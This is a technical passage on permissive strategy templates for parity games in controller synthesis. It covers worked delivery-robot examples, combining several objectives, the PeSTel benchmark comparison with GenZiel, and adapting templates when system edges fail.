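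Even a single winning strategy can be one that no winning template keeps. Let the robot take $a\to b$ and $c\to g$ until it has been through the corridor once. If the traffic lets it out at the desk, it continues with the corridor strategy, and if the traffic lets it out at the crossing, it switches to the alternating strategy. The robot wins either way. The proof needs only the two plays, so it applies unchanged to this one strategy.

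The two templates are also the best available. Every conflict-free winning template must make $c\to f$ unsafe and rule out the play that repeats $a,b,c$. If it marks $a\to b$ as unsafe or co-live, the robot has to take $a\to g$ infinitely often, so every strategy that follows the template also satisfies $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$. If it marks $c\to a$ in either way, a robot that keeps reaching the crossing has to take $c\to g$, which satisfies $\{c\to g\}$. Otherwise, it needs a live group with neither $a\to b$ nor $c\to a$. Leaving aside the useless edge $c\to f$, this group can only be $\{a\to g\}$, $\{c\to g\}$ or $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$. A designer therefore has to give up one of the two kinds of behaviour.

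### Why it matters who owns the goal

The proof depends on the traffic owning $b$ and the staff owning the desk. A strategy template restricts only the system player's own edges, so a live group cannot contain the environment's edge $b\to g$. If it could, the group $\{a\to g,\ b\to g,\ c\to g\}$ would contain every edge into the desk and would require exactly that the robot deliver infinitely often.

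We can get the same effect by changing the graph slightly. Suppose the staff send the robot from the desk to an exit gate $h$, which the robot owns and can leave only by driving back to the bay. The live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g,\ h\to a\}$ contains only the robot's edges. A play takes edges of this group infinitely often exactly when it visits the desk infinitely often, so the group and the unsafe edge $c\to f$ together form a maximally permissive template. The gate gives the robot no new choices, but taking the edge $h\to a$ shows that a delivery has taken place.

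The same idea works for every Büchi game in which the system player owns all the goal vertices. The enlarged template adds to each live group of the usual template all edges that leave a goal vertex and stay in the winning region. A play that visits the goal infinitely often takes some of these edges infinitely often, so it satisfies every enlarged group. A play that visits the goal only finitely often eventually stops taking the added edges and visiting their sources, so it can satisfy the enlarged groups only if it satisfies the original ones. This is impossible because the original groups force a play to visit the goal infinitely often. Inside the winning region, the enlarged template is therefore equivalent to the objective. This too is a worked argument rather than a result from the literature.

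In the three-vertex counterexample, the system player owns the goal $z$, so the live group $\{x\to z,\ z\to x,\ z\to y\}$ keeps every winning strategy. The algorithm loses some of them because it chooses a smaller group than necessary. In the delivery game without the gate, the class of templates itself is too weak. The larger groups do not help avoid conflicts, though, because the conflict test checks each source separately, so $a$ still needs a usable edge of its own in the group, whatever the robot can do at $h$.

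### Staying away from a vertex

Co-Büchi templates lose strategies for a similar reason. Suppose the robot must still avoid the puddle $k$ from some point on, but the staff can no longer leave it in the aisle $r$. From there, they either send it straight back to the dock $p$ or push it through the puddle. The safe core is still $\{p\}$, and the algorithm again marks $p\to r$ as co-live.

The robot could instead keep visiting the aisle until the staff first push it through the puddle, and then stay at the dock forever. This strategy wins because the robot gets wet at most once. But if the staff never push it through the puddle, the robot takes $p\to r$ infinitely often and violates the template.

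No winning template keeps this strategy. At the dock, the strategy takes only $p\to r$ when the staff are kind and only $p\to p$ after a push through the puddle. A template that the strategy follows therefore cannot mark either edge as unsafe or co-live, and any live group must contain both. Such a template does not restrict the robot at all, so it also lets the robot keep entering the aisle forever while the staff push it through the puddle every time.

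An extra system vertex after the puddle is a less neat solution than the gate. If we marked the only edge out of this vertex as co-live, the template would describe the objective exactly, but it would fail the conflict test because the vertex would have no edge left to use infinitely often. The template also wouldn't show which choice at the dock keeps the robot out of the puddle.

### Losses that come from the parity algorithm

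The parity algorithm directs plays toward the highest even priority even where a lower one is enough. Suppose that in the two-vertex game, the dock $p$ has priority 0 and the round $q$ has priority 2. Every play wins, because a robot that waits forever sees only priority 0 and a robot that keeps making rounds keeps seeing priority 2. The empty template is therefore winning and maximally permissive. But because the system player's attractor to $q$ covers the whole game, the algorithm immediately returns the live group $\{p\to q\}$, which excludes the memoryless strategy that always waits.

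Anand and colleagues give a larger example in which the system player could win by looping forever at a vertex of priority 0, but the live group forces it towards a vertex of priority 2. Excluding the loop matters when a second objective forbids the priority 2 vertex, because the combined template then seems to leave no solution.

The template also excludes some winning strategies because of the co-live edges that the algorithm finds in smaller games. In the following example game, the robot again has a choice only at its dock.

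| Vertex | Owner | Priority | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock $p$ | system | 2 | $p\to p$, $p\to k$ |
| puddle $k$ | environment | 3 | $k\to w$ |
| hall $w$ | environment | 2 | $w\to w$, $w\to h$ |
| charger $h$ | environment | 4 | $h\to p$ |

The highest priority is 4. The staff can keep the robot in the hall, so the attractor to $h$ contains only $h$. The algorithm deletes $h$ and solves the game on $p$, $k$ and $w$. In this smaller game, the highest priority is 3, and the system player wins from $p$ and $w$ without visiting $k$ again. The algorithm marks $p\to k$ as co-live and keeps this mark when it returns to the full game.

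In the full game, the mark is unnecessary. After taking $p\to k$, the robot can return to the dock only through the charger. If it takes this edge infinitely often, it visits priority 4 infinitely often and wins. In all other plays, the robot eventually stays at the dock or in the hall and wins with priority 2. The empty template would again be enough, but the algorithm's template excludes the memoryless strategy that always takes $p\to k$.

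A program could remove such marks afterwards by deleting one at a time and looking for a losing play that satisfies the rest. This test works because a conflict-free template is winning exactly when every play from the winning region that satisfies the template also satisfies the objective. If a losing play satisfied the template, the system player could move along that play and switch to the rotating strategy if the environment player deviated. This strategy would follow the template but could lose.

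To do this, the program restricts the graph to the winning region and deletes the unsafe and co-live edges. For each odd priority $i$, it then keeps only the vertices of priority at most $i$ and splits the graph into strongly connected components, parts in which every vertex can reach every other. If a component contains a source of a live group but no edge of that group, the program deletes the group's sources there and splits the component again. If a surviving component has at least one edge and a vertex of priority $i$, there is a losing play, and the program restores the mark. The search takes polynomial time. Phalakarn and colleagues prove that removing marks never makes a template less permissive. In both examples above, the procedure leaves the empty template.

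It cannot recover strategies outside the class. For example, the maintenance crew's template still has to include a conditional live group to allow both endless rest and endless blocking and clearing.

### Freedom lost when a strategy is extracted

A controller can lose further freedom when it turns the template into one strategy. The rotating strategy deletes every co-live edge, although the template allows each one to be used finitely many times. Phalakarn and colleagues show that, because of this deletion, the choice of co-live edges matters even between equally permissive templates. In their example, the template allows the same plays whether $u\to v$, $v\to u$ or both edges are co-live. But after the deletion, a play can begin with $u\to v$ only if that edge is not co-live.

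Phalakarn and colleagues propose a randomised extraction that keeps co-live edges available. The controller chooses edges with probabilities proportional to their weights, and every time it uses a co-live edge, it multiplies that edge's weight by a number $\alpha<1$. They conclude that the controller uses the edge infinitely often with probability zero.

This conclusion does not hold in general. Take the patrol robot that must eventually stay at its dock, with $p\to q$ co-live and both edges starting at weight 1. After $k$ rounds, the robot leaves the dock with probability

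$$\frac{\alpha^k}{1+\alpha^k}$$

at each step. This probability is small for large $k$, but it stays the same until the robot leaves again. The robot therefore leaves again with probability 1, however many rounds it has already made, and it makes infinitely many rounds. Reducing the weight at every visit to the dock, instead of at every use of the edge, would solve the problem. The probabilities would then have a finite sum, so the robot would leave only finitely often with probability 1. In their templates for simultaneous moves, Anand and colleagues require such a finite sum for the probabilities of co-live actions.

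### Compared with bounded multi-strategies

The permissive multi-strategy of Bernet and colleagues allows all the behavior of memoryless winning strategies but limits delay. A template may exclude a memoryless winning strategy, though it allows any finite delay. The table compares them on the delivery game, with $c\to f$ unsafe in both templates.

| Winning strategy | Live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ | Live group $\{c\to g\}$ | Multi-strategy of Bernet and colleagues |
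|---|---|---|---|
| always $a\to g$ and $c\to g$ | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| always $a\to g$ and $c\to a$ | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| always $a\to b$ and $c\to g$ | excludes | keeps | keeps |
| always $c\to a$; alternate at $a$, starting with $a\to g$ | keeps | excludes | keeps |
| always $c\to a$; take $a\to b$ $n$ times before the $n$th $a\to g$ | keeps | excludes | excludes |

The multi-strategy keeps the alternating strategy only because its bound counts the useless vertex $f$.

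An example from Bernet and colleagues shows the advantage of templates more clearly. The system player owns all three vertices $l$, $r$ and $z$, with edges $l\to r$, $l\to z$, $z\to r$, $r\to l$ and $r\to r$, and wins if it visits $z$ only finitely often. One maximal memoryless multi-strategy blocks $l\to z$, and the only other one blocks $r\to l$. A multi-strategy that contains both needs memory and has to fix some limit, for example that the token may return from $r$ to $l$ only if it has passed through $z$ fewer than five times. The template consists of the single co-live edge $l\to z$. Every winning strategy follows this template, because $l\to z$ is the only edge into $z$ and so can be taken only finitely often.

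## Adding objectives one at a time

An engineer who has a template for one objective can add a second objective by computing its template separately and combining the marks of the two. This works as long as the marks do not contradict each other. If they do, the only strategy that satisfies both objectives may be one that a template excludes.

Anand and colleagues had in mind control problems where the game graph describes a machine and its surroundings. A new requirement assigns new priorities to the vertices but leaves the graph unchanged.

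### Several parity objectives on one graph

A generalized parity game has $k$ priority functions $\mathbb P_1,\dots,\mathbb P_k$ on the same graph. The system player wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even under every one of them:

$$\Phi=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Parity}(\mathbb P_i).$$

The delivery robot's objectives "$g$ infinitely often" and "$b$ only finitely often" fit into a single priority function, but other pairs do not. For example, the robot that has to keep returning to two desks from one junction loses if it eventually visits only one of them. Under a single priority function, the highest priority on the route to each desk would therefore have to be odd. The highest priority on the combined route would then also be odd, although a robot that keeps visiting both desks should win.

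The system player may be able to achieve each objective separately but not both together. For example, the patrol robot can choose to guarantee infinitely many rounds or to guarantee only finitely many.

*Generalized Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2007) proves that deciding whether the system player wins from a given vertex is co-NP-complete. The problem is already this hard with two objectives and any number of priorities, or with three priorities and any number of objectives. If both numbers are fixed, it takes polynomial time. Anand and colleagues call the two-objective case NP-complete, which is correct for the opposite question, whether the environment player wins.

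The proof for two objectives turns a propositional formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers a choice of literals $x_j$ or $\neg x_j$. The system player names a clause, the environment player answers with a literal from it, and the token returns to the start. The first priority function gives $x_j$ priority $2j+1$ and $\neg x_j$ priority $2j+2$, and the second swaps the two values. All other vertices have priority 1. (Chatterjee and colleagues state the priorities from the environment player's side, so theirs are lower by one.)

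Let $j$ be the largest index for which the environment player uses $x_j$ or $\neg x_j$ infinitely often. If it uses both infinitely often, the highest recurring priority is $2j+2$ under both functions, and the system player wins. If it uses only one infinitely often, the highest recurring priority is $2j+1$ under one of the functions, and the environment player wins. If the environment player always answers according to a satisfying assignment, it never uses both literals of a variable, so it wins.

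If no assignment satisfies the formula, every memoryless environment strategy answers some clause with $x_i$ and another with $\neg x_i$. The system player wins by alternating between these two clauses, so it has to remember which one it named last. Considering only memoryless environment strategies is enough because the environment player never needs memory in generalized parity games. The system player wins exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

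Several objectives can be merged into a single parity objective by using an automaton as extra memory. According to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), the automaton for two parity objectives must grow exponentially in the worst case.

Chatterjee and colleagues instead extend Zielonka's recursion to several objectives. Their algorithm, which later papers call GenZiel, picks one objective at each step, lowers its highest priorities in a recursive call and leaves the other objectives unchanged. It always finds the whole winning region. If objective $i$ has priorities from 0 to $2d_i$ and $D=d_1+\dots+d_k$, it takes time

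$$O(m\,n^{2D})\cdot\binom{D}{d_1,\dots,d_k}.$$

The last factor is the number of orders in which the recursion can work through the priorities of all the objectives.

### Combining templates

The composition algorithm of Anand and colleagues solves an ordinary parity game for each objective and only then looks at the objectives together:

1. Compute a template and a winning region $W_i$ for each objective on its own.
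2. Let $W$ be the intersection of all the regions $W_i$. Put all the co-live edges into one set $D$ and all the live groups into one set $\mathcal H$.
3. Look for conflicts at the vertices of $W$, counting only edges that stay in $W$.
4. If there are no conflicts, mark the system edges that leave $W$ as unsafe and return the template.
5. Otherwise, discard the co-live edges and live groups, require the play to visit the conflicting vertices only finitely often, and start again on the graph restricted to $W$.

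The test in step 3 also finds vertices with no edge that stays in $W$. For example, a system vertex with two edges can belong to two winning regions even if one edge leaves the first region and the other leaves the second.

When a new objective arrives, the algorithm keeps the current template and region. In step 1, it solves the game only for the new objective and only on the current region's vertices. It recomputes the older templates only if it finds a conflict.

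Suppose the delivery robot already has its template for "$g$ infinitely often", and the warehouse later asks it to use the corridor only finitely often. The algorithm solves the new game on $a$, $b$, $c$ and $g$ and makes $a\to b$ co-live. This does not conflict with the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$, so the algorithm adds the co-live mark to the existing template. If the robot has been alternating between the lane and the corridor, it can continue for a while, as long as it eventually stops using the corridor.

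### Resolving a conflict

To make the play visit a set $U$ of conflicting vertices only finitely often, the algorithm changes priorities. It treats every objective as having priorities from 0 to an odd number $2d+1$, even if no vertex has the highest one, and gives all vertices in $U$ the priority $2d+1$. Anand and colleagues prove that a play satisfies the changed objective $\mathrm{Parity}(\mathbb P')$ exactly when it satisfies

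$$\mathrm{Parity}(\mathbb P)\ \wedge\ \Diamond\Box\neg U .$$

If a play satisfies the changed objective, its highest recurring priority is even and therefore below $2d+1$, so the play visits $U$ only finitely often. The vertices it visits infinitely often have kept their old priorities, so it also satisfies the original objective. Conversely, a play that satisfies the original objective and eventually avoids $U$ also satisfies the changed objective, because the change affects none of the vertices it visits infinitely often. The changed objective is still a parity objective on the same graph, so the algorithm can use the same template computation in the next round.

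The following game, which is not from the literature, needs two rounds. A robot has an old charger $u$ next to an old hall $x$ and a new charger $w$ next to a new hall $y$. The robot owns the halls, with edges $x\to u$, $x\to y$, $y\to y$ and $y\to w$. The environment player owns the chargers, whose only edges are $u\to x$ and $w\to y$. The robot must charge infinitely often, at either charger. Later the engineer decides to retire the old charger, so the robot may use $u$ only finitely often.

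The first template consists of the live group $\{x\to u,\ y\to w\}$, and the second makes $x\to u$ co-live. Both winning regions contain all four vertices. Hall $x$ has a conflict because its only edge in the live group is co-live. The edge $x\to y$ is free, but it is not in the group because moving to the new hall does not yet charge the robot.

In the second round, $x$ has the top odd priority in both objectives. The algorithm now returns the live groups $\{x\to y\}$ and $\{y\to w\}$ and no co-live edges. A robot in the old hall may charge there any finite number of times but must eventually move to the new hall, where it must keep charging at $w$ and from which it can't return. The combined template has no conflict, and the region still contains all four vertices. Requiring the robot to leave $x$ has no drawback here, because it can return to $x$ only through the old charger.

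### Soundness and running time

Every strategy that follows the returned template wins all the objectives from $W$. A play that starts in $W$ stays there, because the system player's edges out of $W$ are unsafe and the environment player has no edge out of the regions $W_i$. The play also satisfies the co-live and live-group conditions for every objective from the last round, so it satisfies these objectives. It then satisfies the original objectives too, by the result about changed priorities. Since there is no conflict, at least one strategy follows the template.

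If the algorithm finds no conflict in the first round, $W$ is the exact winning region, since the system player cannot win all the objectives from a vertex where it cannot win one of them. For the same reason, the first intersection is always an upper bound on the winning region. In the charger example, the final region equals this bound, so it is exact even though a conflict occurred. If the final region is smaller than the first intersection, the algorithm does not show whether the system player can win from the vertices that are in the intersection but not in the final region.

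The algorithm terminates because $W$ never grows and a vertex with the top odd priority keeps it. Every round except the last either removes a vertex from $W$ or gives another vertex this priority. Anand and colleagues allow for up to $n^2$ rounds. In each round, they count $n^{2d+1}$ steps per objective, where $2d+1$ is now the top priority of the objective with the most priorities. This gives

$$O(k\,n^{2d+3}).$$

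The count overestimates the number of rounds. Each vertex can leave $W$ only once and receive the top priority only once, so about $2n$ rounds are enough. The count also underestimates the exponent, because $n^{2d+1}$ leaves out an additional constant in the exponent of the paper's bound for parity templates. Neither error changes the comparison with GenZiel. The composition algorithm's exponent depends on the single objective with the most priorities, and the number of objectives is only a factor, while GenZiel's exponent depends on the sum over all objectives. For ten objectives with priorities 0, 1 and 2, the bounds are proportional to $10\,n^5$ for the composition algorithm and $10!\,m\,n^{20}$ for GenZiel.

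When every objective uses only priorities 0, 1 and 2, the composition algorithm takes polynomial time for any number of objectives. Chatterjee and colleagues show that finding the exact winning region for this class of games is co-NP-hard. Unless P = NP, the composition algorithm and any other polynomial-time algorithm for this class must therefore miss winning vertices in some games.

### Solutions that the algorithm misses

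Even the two-vertex game shows this. Let the first objective give $p$ priority 0 and $q$ priority 2. Every play wins, but the parity algorithm still returns the live group $\{p\to q\}$. The second objective is to visit $q$ only finitely often, and its template makes $p\to q$ co-live. The robot can satisfy both objectives from either vertex by waiting at the dock forever.

The only edge in the live group is co-live, so the algorithm finds a conflict at $p$ and requires the robot to visit $p$ only finitely often. But every play in this game visits $p$ infinitely often. The robot therefore loses both changed objectives from every vertex, and the algorithm returns an empty region.

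If the first objective is instead "$q$ infinitely often", with priority 1 at $p$ and 2 at $q$, the parity algorithm returns the same live group, $\{p\to q\}$, and the second template is unchanged. But the two objectives now contradict each other, so the correct region is empty. A method that used only the two templates would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

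In the first case, the live group is redundant, so the procedure for removing unnecessary marks from a template would delete it. The combined template would then consist of the co-live edge $p\to q$. The dock would still have $p\to p$, and the algorithm would return both vertices.

Removing redundant marks does not help if the template needs its live group. Suppose the direct lane from the bay to the desk is a vertex $\ell$, so the edges $a\to\ell$ and $\ell\to g$ replace $a\to g$. The environment player owns the lane but has no choice there. For "$g$ infinitely often", the algorithm returns the live group $\{a\to\ell,\ c\to g\}$. The warehouse then closes the lane for repairs after a transition period of unknown length, so the robot gets a second objective, "$\ell$ only finitely often". This makes $a\to\ell$ co-live.

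The robot can still meet both objectives by always taking $a\to b$ and $c\to g$. But the bay now has a conflict, since $a\to\ell$ is its only edge in the live group. The algorithm requires the robot to visit the bay only finitely often. Every cycle outside the stairwell passes through the bay, so this is impossible, and the algorithm again returns an empty region.

Here the live group is not redundant, since without it the robot could go round $a,b,c$ forever. The combined template also has no followers. The robot would eventually have to satisfy the group at the crossing, but the traffic can keep it from getting there. If the live group for the first objective had been $\{c\to g\}$, there would have been no conflict, and the algorithm would have found the whole region.

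The delivery game has no greatest winning template, so an engineer has to choose one before knowing which objective will come next. She could store several templates for each objective and try all the combinations, but with just two templates for each of $k$ objectives, there would be up to $2^k$ combinations. The search would also fail if the only solution followed none of the stored templates.

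### The PeSTel experiments

Anand and colleagues implemented the algorithm in C++ as a tool called PeSTel and tested it on an eight-core laptop processor with a limit of ten seconds per game. They compared it with GenZiel and three algorithms from *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (Bruyère, Pérez and colleagues, 2019). These three first run a partial solver, a faster method that identifies the winner from some vertices and leaves the others undecided, and then use GenZiel only on the undecided part.

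The tests used two sets of games, both based on parity games from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that construct controllers from temporal-logic specifications. For the 200 games in Benchmark A, Anand and colleagues split one parity objective into several with priorities 0, 1 and 2. Each requires, in effect, that if a certain odd priority recurs, a higher even one recurs too. Together they are equivalent to the original objective, so an ordinary parity solver could have solved these games directly.

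Benchmark B contains more than 1,400 games, built by adding random parity objectives to existing parity games. The generator selects half the vertices at random and divides them evenly among the priorities up to a chosen maximum. It then gives each remaining vertex a random priority.

| Test | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | Games in which PeSTel was faster | Timeouts, PeSTel | Timeouts, GenZiel |
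|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, all objectives at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark B, all objectives at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% | 1 | 0 |
| Benchmark B, one objective at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% | 2 | 0 |

Anand and colleagues write that PeSTel was the fastest in more than 90% of the games in both benchmarks. Their figures support this for Benchmark B but not for Benchmark A, where PeSTel was faster than GenZiel in 74% of the games. The figure for both sets together is 90%, mainly because Benchmark B is seven times as large as Benchmark A.

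When all objectives are available from the start, PeSTel is faster than GenZiel in most comparisons but has a higher mean running time, so it must be much slower on a minority of games. According to Anand and colleagues, these are games in which no vertex is winning for all the objectives. GenZiel detects this early, whereas PeSTel first computes most of the templates separately.

PeSTel's advantage is clearer when the objectives arrive one at a time. Its mean rises by about half compared with solving everything at once, while GenZiel's more than quadruples because GenZiel solves the whole game again after each addition. A new objective can only shrink the winning region, so GenZiel could work only on the previous region instead. That version would have been a stronger competitor, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap it would close.

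On average, the combinations with partial solvers did no better than GenZiel alone. With one objective at a time, they averaged between 215 and 394 ms, and PeSTel was faster in at least 97% of the games. With all the objectives of Benchmark B at once, they also failed to find the complete winning region in 28, 27 and 2 games, although in theory they should always find it. On some random games, they even returned vertices from which the system player does not win. Anand and colleagues could not tell whether the error was in the code or in the theory.

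### How much the full regions prove

Anand and colleagues report that PeSTel returned the full winning region in every benchmark game, although it is incomplete in theory. This can only hold for the runs that finished within ten seconds, because one run in Benchmark B timed out with all objectives at once and two timed out with objectives added one at a time.

The remaining result is still strong as a count, but many of the games may have been easy to get right. If the true winning region is empty, a sound algorithm can't miss any of it. Anand and colleagues mention that PeSTel was slow on such games but don't say how many there were. They also don't report in how many games the algorithm found a conflict. The algorithm is proven exact when it finds no conflict, so only games with a conflict and a non-empty winning region test whether it loses solutions in practice.

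Random objectives are also a poor model of how requirements change. An engineer often adds a requirement because of something the machine already does, such as using a lane that now needs repairs. The new objective then restricts exactly the edges that the earlier template relies on. Random priorities are unrelated to the earlier objectives, so they may produce this kind of conflict less often.

Bruyère and colleagues had tested their algorithms on 152 games built from competition specifications. Each specification consists of several requirements, and they translated each requirement into its own automaton, which gave one parity objective. The games have on average 4.5 objectives and about 207,000 vertices, with at most 17 objectives. Their Python implementation of GenZiel solved 128 games within a minute each and timed out on the other 24. Combining GenZiel with the simplest partial solver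 raised the number solved to 130.

These games would have been a good test for PeSTel, since GenZiel never reached its time limit in Anand and colleagues' own benchmarks. Anand and colleagues say that PeSTel was also faster than all the other algorithms on these games, but they left the results out because many of the games have only one objective, which makes them trivial for this purpose. But the games average 4.5 objectives, so others must have several, and separate figures for those would have been informative. The games are less suitable for testing objectives added one at a time, because their graphs are products of the automata, so each new requirement changes the graph.

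Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the comparison. The three authors developed the tool at MPI-SWS, whose project page, *Permissive Strategy Templates (PeSTels)*, lists further papers up to 2026 by the group and its collaborators, most of which extend templates to other kinds of games. Phalakarn and colleagues, who work independently of the group, extended templates to stochastic games.

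### Making the method complete

The most general controllers of Baier and colleagues keep every winning strategy for a single objective. Anand and colleagues claim that this approach restricts its controllers considerably when it combines several objectives, and so loses solutions that templates keep. They give no example to support this.

A simpler remedy follows from the way Bruyère and colleagues use partial solvers, although they did not apply it to templates. The composition algorithm can itself serve as a partial solver. The system player wins from every vertex the algorithm returns and from the system player's attractor to those vertices. The environment player wins from every vertex outside the first intersection and from its attractor to those vertices. If any vertices remain, GenZiel can determine who wins from them on the smaller graph.

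In the game with the separate lane, the composition algorithm returns nothing, and the environment player wins only from the stairwell $f$. GenZiel would then have to solve the game on the other five vertices and would find that the system player wins from all of them. In the worst case, such a combination takes as long as GenZiel alone. It would also give the robot only a single winning strategy on those five vertices, so there would be no template to build on there when the requirements next change.

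## Adapting when actions become unavailable

A machine can lose some of its moves while its controller is running, for example when a motor fails, a lane closes or a door jams. In the game, such a fault removes system edges but leaves the objective unchanged. If environment edges were removed instead, the strategy would not need to change, because a strategy that wins against every environment behavior also wins when the environment has fewer options.

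In *Quantitative Reductions and Vertex-Ranked Infinite Games* (2018), a fault instead moves the token to a vertex that the system player did not choose, as if the robot skidded into the stairwell on its way to the desk. The system player then wants a strategy that stays safe despite as many such faults as possible. When edges disappear, the system player has fewer moves, but those that remain still work as intended. Anand and colleagues knew of only one earlier method that could handle lost edges without solving the game again. It was developed by Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger and was limited to Büchi objectives.

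### Permanent loss

Let $F$ be the set of edges that the system player has lost for good. The fault-correction algorithm of Anand and colleagues has three steps:

1. Add $F$ to the unsafe edges of the template.
2. If the new template is conflict-free, return it.
3. Otherwise, delete $F$ from the graph and compute a new template for the remaining game.

The check in step 2 takes linear time. If only one edge breaks, only its source can develop a conflict, so the program can skip all other vertices. If there is no conflict, the controller leaves the edge out of its rotation at that vertex.

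A strategy that follows the new template uses no lost edge and still follows the old template, so it wins. If the new template is conflict-free, the rotating strategy follows it and wins from the whole old winning region. Removing some of the system player's moves cannot enlarge this region, so it is still the exact winning region. The controller can also change strategy in the middle of a play, because a finite prefix does not affect who wins a parity game.

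The algorithm is also complete, meaning it finds a winning strategy from every vertex where one still exists. Anand and colleagues justify this by noting that safety templates are maximally permissive, which explains why marking $F$ as unsafe excludes no strategy that the damaged machine could carry out. But the old template's live groups and co-live edges may exclude every remaining winning strategy, so completeness depends on step 3, which solves the damaged game from scratch with an exact algorithm. In the worst case, this takes as long as the original computation.

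When a program carries out step 3, it can restrict the search to the old winning region, because no vertex outside that region can become winning. If a vertex has lost all its edges, the program must first add an edge from it to a losing vertex, because the algorithm assumes that every vertex has an outgoing edge.

### Broken edges in the delivery game

The delivery robot's template for the objective "$g$ infinitely often" consists of the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ and the unsafe edge $c\to f$. The table shows what happens when the robot loses one of its five edges.

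| Lost edge | Conflict | Live group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $a\to b$ | none | $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ |
| $a\to g$ | at the bay $a$ | $\{c\to g\}$ |
| $c\to a$ | none | $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ |
| $c\to g$ | at the crossing $c$ | $\{a\to g\}$ |
| $c\to f$ | none | $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ |

Without $a\to g$, the bay still has the edge $a\to b$ but no usable edge in the live group. No strategy follows the old template any more, because the traffic can keep the robot on the loop $a,b,g$. The robot can still deliver infinitely often by always taking $a\to b$ and $c\to g$. When the algorithm solves the game again, the live group becomes $\{c\to g\}$, because only $c$ has a system edge into the desk. The winning region is still $\{a,b,c,g\}$.

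The conflict at the crossing after the loss of $c\to g$ is a false alarm, because the conflict test checks each vertex separately. A robot that always takes $a\to g$ and $c\to a$ follows the old template, and it can continue unchanged if it was already doing so before the fault.

The choice of template also affects which faults require a new computation. If the engineer had started with the live group $\{c\to g\}$, losing $a\to g$ would have caused no conflict.

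Now suppose the robot must also use the corridor only finitely often, so $a\to b$ is co-live. If it loses $a\to g$, the only edge left at the bay is co-live, and solving the game again doesn't help. Every cycle among $a,b,c,g$ passes through the bay and now continues into the corridor. So a robot that delivers infinitely often also uses the corridor infinitely often, whatever the traffic does, and the new winning region is empty.

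The winning region can also shrink without becoming empty. If "$b$ only finitely often" is the sole objective, the robot can initially win from all five vertices. After it loses $a\to g$, it can win only from $c$ and $f$, by driving down the stairs and staying there. From the other three vertices, the traffic can keep it on the loop $a,b,g$ forever. The conflict again appears only at the bay. When a conflict appears, the engineer therefore has to solve the game again to find out whether the task is still possible and from which vertices.

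### Several objectives

The completeness result covers a single parity objective. If the template came from the composition algorithm, re-solving the game means rerunning that algorithm, which can miss solutions.

Suppose the patrol robot has a second round $r$, with edges $p\to r$ and $r\to p$. Its first objective gives $p$ priority 0 and both rounds priority 2, and its second is to visit $q$ only finitely often. The combined template has the live group $\{p\to q,\ p\to r\}$ and the co-live edge $p\to q$, which do not conflict because $p\to r$ is not co-live. If $p\to r$ becomes unavailable, only the two-vertex game remains. The composition algorithm then returns an empty region for these objectives, although the robot can satisfy both by waiting at the dock forever. An exact solver for several objectives, such as GenZiel, would find this solution.

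### Edges that come and go

Many faults are temporary. Let $E_t$ be the set of edges available at step $t$, and let $F$ now contain every edge that is missing at some step. Treating all of $F$ as permanently lost would make the robot avoid a lane forever because of an occasional closure.

Anand and colleagues instead describe an online strategy that a player can follow knowing only which edges are available now. It never takes unsafe or co-live edges. At a source of a live group, it takes an edge of the group whenever one is available, alternating if there are several. Otherwise it takes any other permitted edge that is available. If the template has no conflict even without $F$, this strategy wins however the available edges change.

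If there is a conflict, the guarantee depends on the edges becoming available again. Anand and colleagues call the changing edge sets a *guaranteed availability fault* if, in every play that visits a vertex $v$ infinitely often, each faulty edge from $v$ is available at infinitely many of those visits.

Under this assumption, they give a simple test for the templates that the parity algorithm computes. The system player can still win from the whole winning region if every system vertex there has an outgoing edge outside

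$$S\cup D\cup F .$$

This is the first condition for a conflict-free template, with $F$ added to the unsafe edges. The second condition, on live groups, is no longer necessary. This test takes linear time, like the conflict test.

When a vertex passes the test, the online strategy always has a permitted move there. If a play keeps returning to a source of a live group, the group's edges at that source become available infinitely often and the strategy takes them infinitely often, so the play satisfies the template. If a vertex is a source of several live groups, their edges may be available at different times, so alternating between them needs some care. A controller that always takes the available live-group edge it has gone longest without using will use each of them infinitely often.

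In the delivery game, the robot can cope with temporary closures of both $a\to g$ and $c\to g$, since $a\to b$ stays available at the bay and $c\to a$ at the crossing. It circles through the corridor until one of its routes to the desk opens at the right moment. If both routes closed for good, hostile traffic could prevent every delivery. The result for temporary closures holds against any traffic but does not limit how long a delivery may take.

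The robot may never deliver even if a lane is open most of the time. Suppose it has permanently lost $c\to g$, and the direct lane $a\to g$ is closed at every step that is a multiple of three. The robot starts at the bay at step 0, finds the lane closed and takes the corridor. If the traffic sends it to the crossing, it has to return to the bay, where it arrives at step 3 and finds the lane closed again. The traffic can repeat this forever, so the robot never delivers, although the lane is open two thirds of the time. This pattern is not a guaranteed availability fault, because the definition concerns whether the lane is open when the robot is at the bay.

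If instead the lane is open on each visit with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever happened before, then a robot that keeps returning will find it open infinitely often with probability 1. The definition requires availability in every possible play, but the proof needs it only for edges in live groups, and only in plays that the online strategy produces.

A vertex fails the test if all its permitted edges are faulty. This happens at the bay if $a\to b$ is co-live and $a\to g$ is faulty. If the lane keeps closing when the robot arrives, the robot has to enter the corridor infinitely often and loses. If the lane is closed at only finitely many visits, the robot could use the corridor each time and still win, but the online strategy excludes co-live edges, so it has no move. The extraction method of Phalakarn and colleagues keeps co-live edges in the game, so a controller based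 on it could take $a\to b$ while the lane is closed.

Anand and colleagues do not give an algorithm for games that fail the test. They suggest reporting the affected vertices to the engineer, who can plan extra maintenance or protective hardware for the actuators behind the faulty edges. In their work on shields, they use the same two approaches to permanent and occasional faults for learned policies.

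### How often random faults cause conflicts

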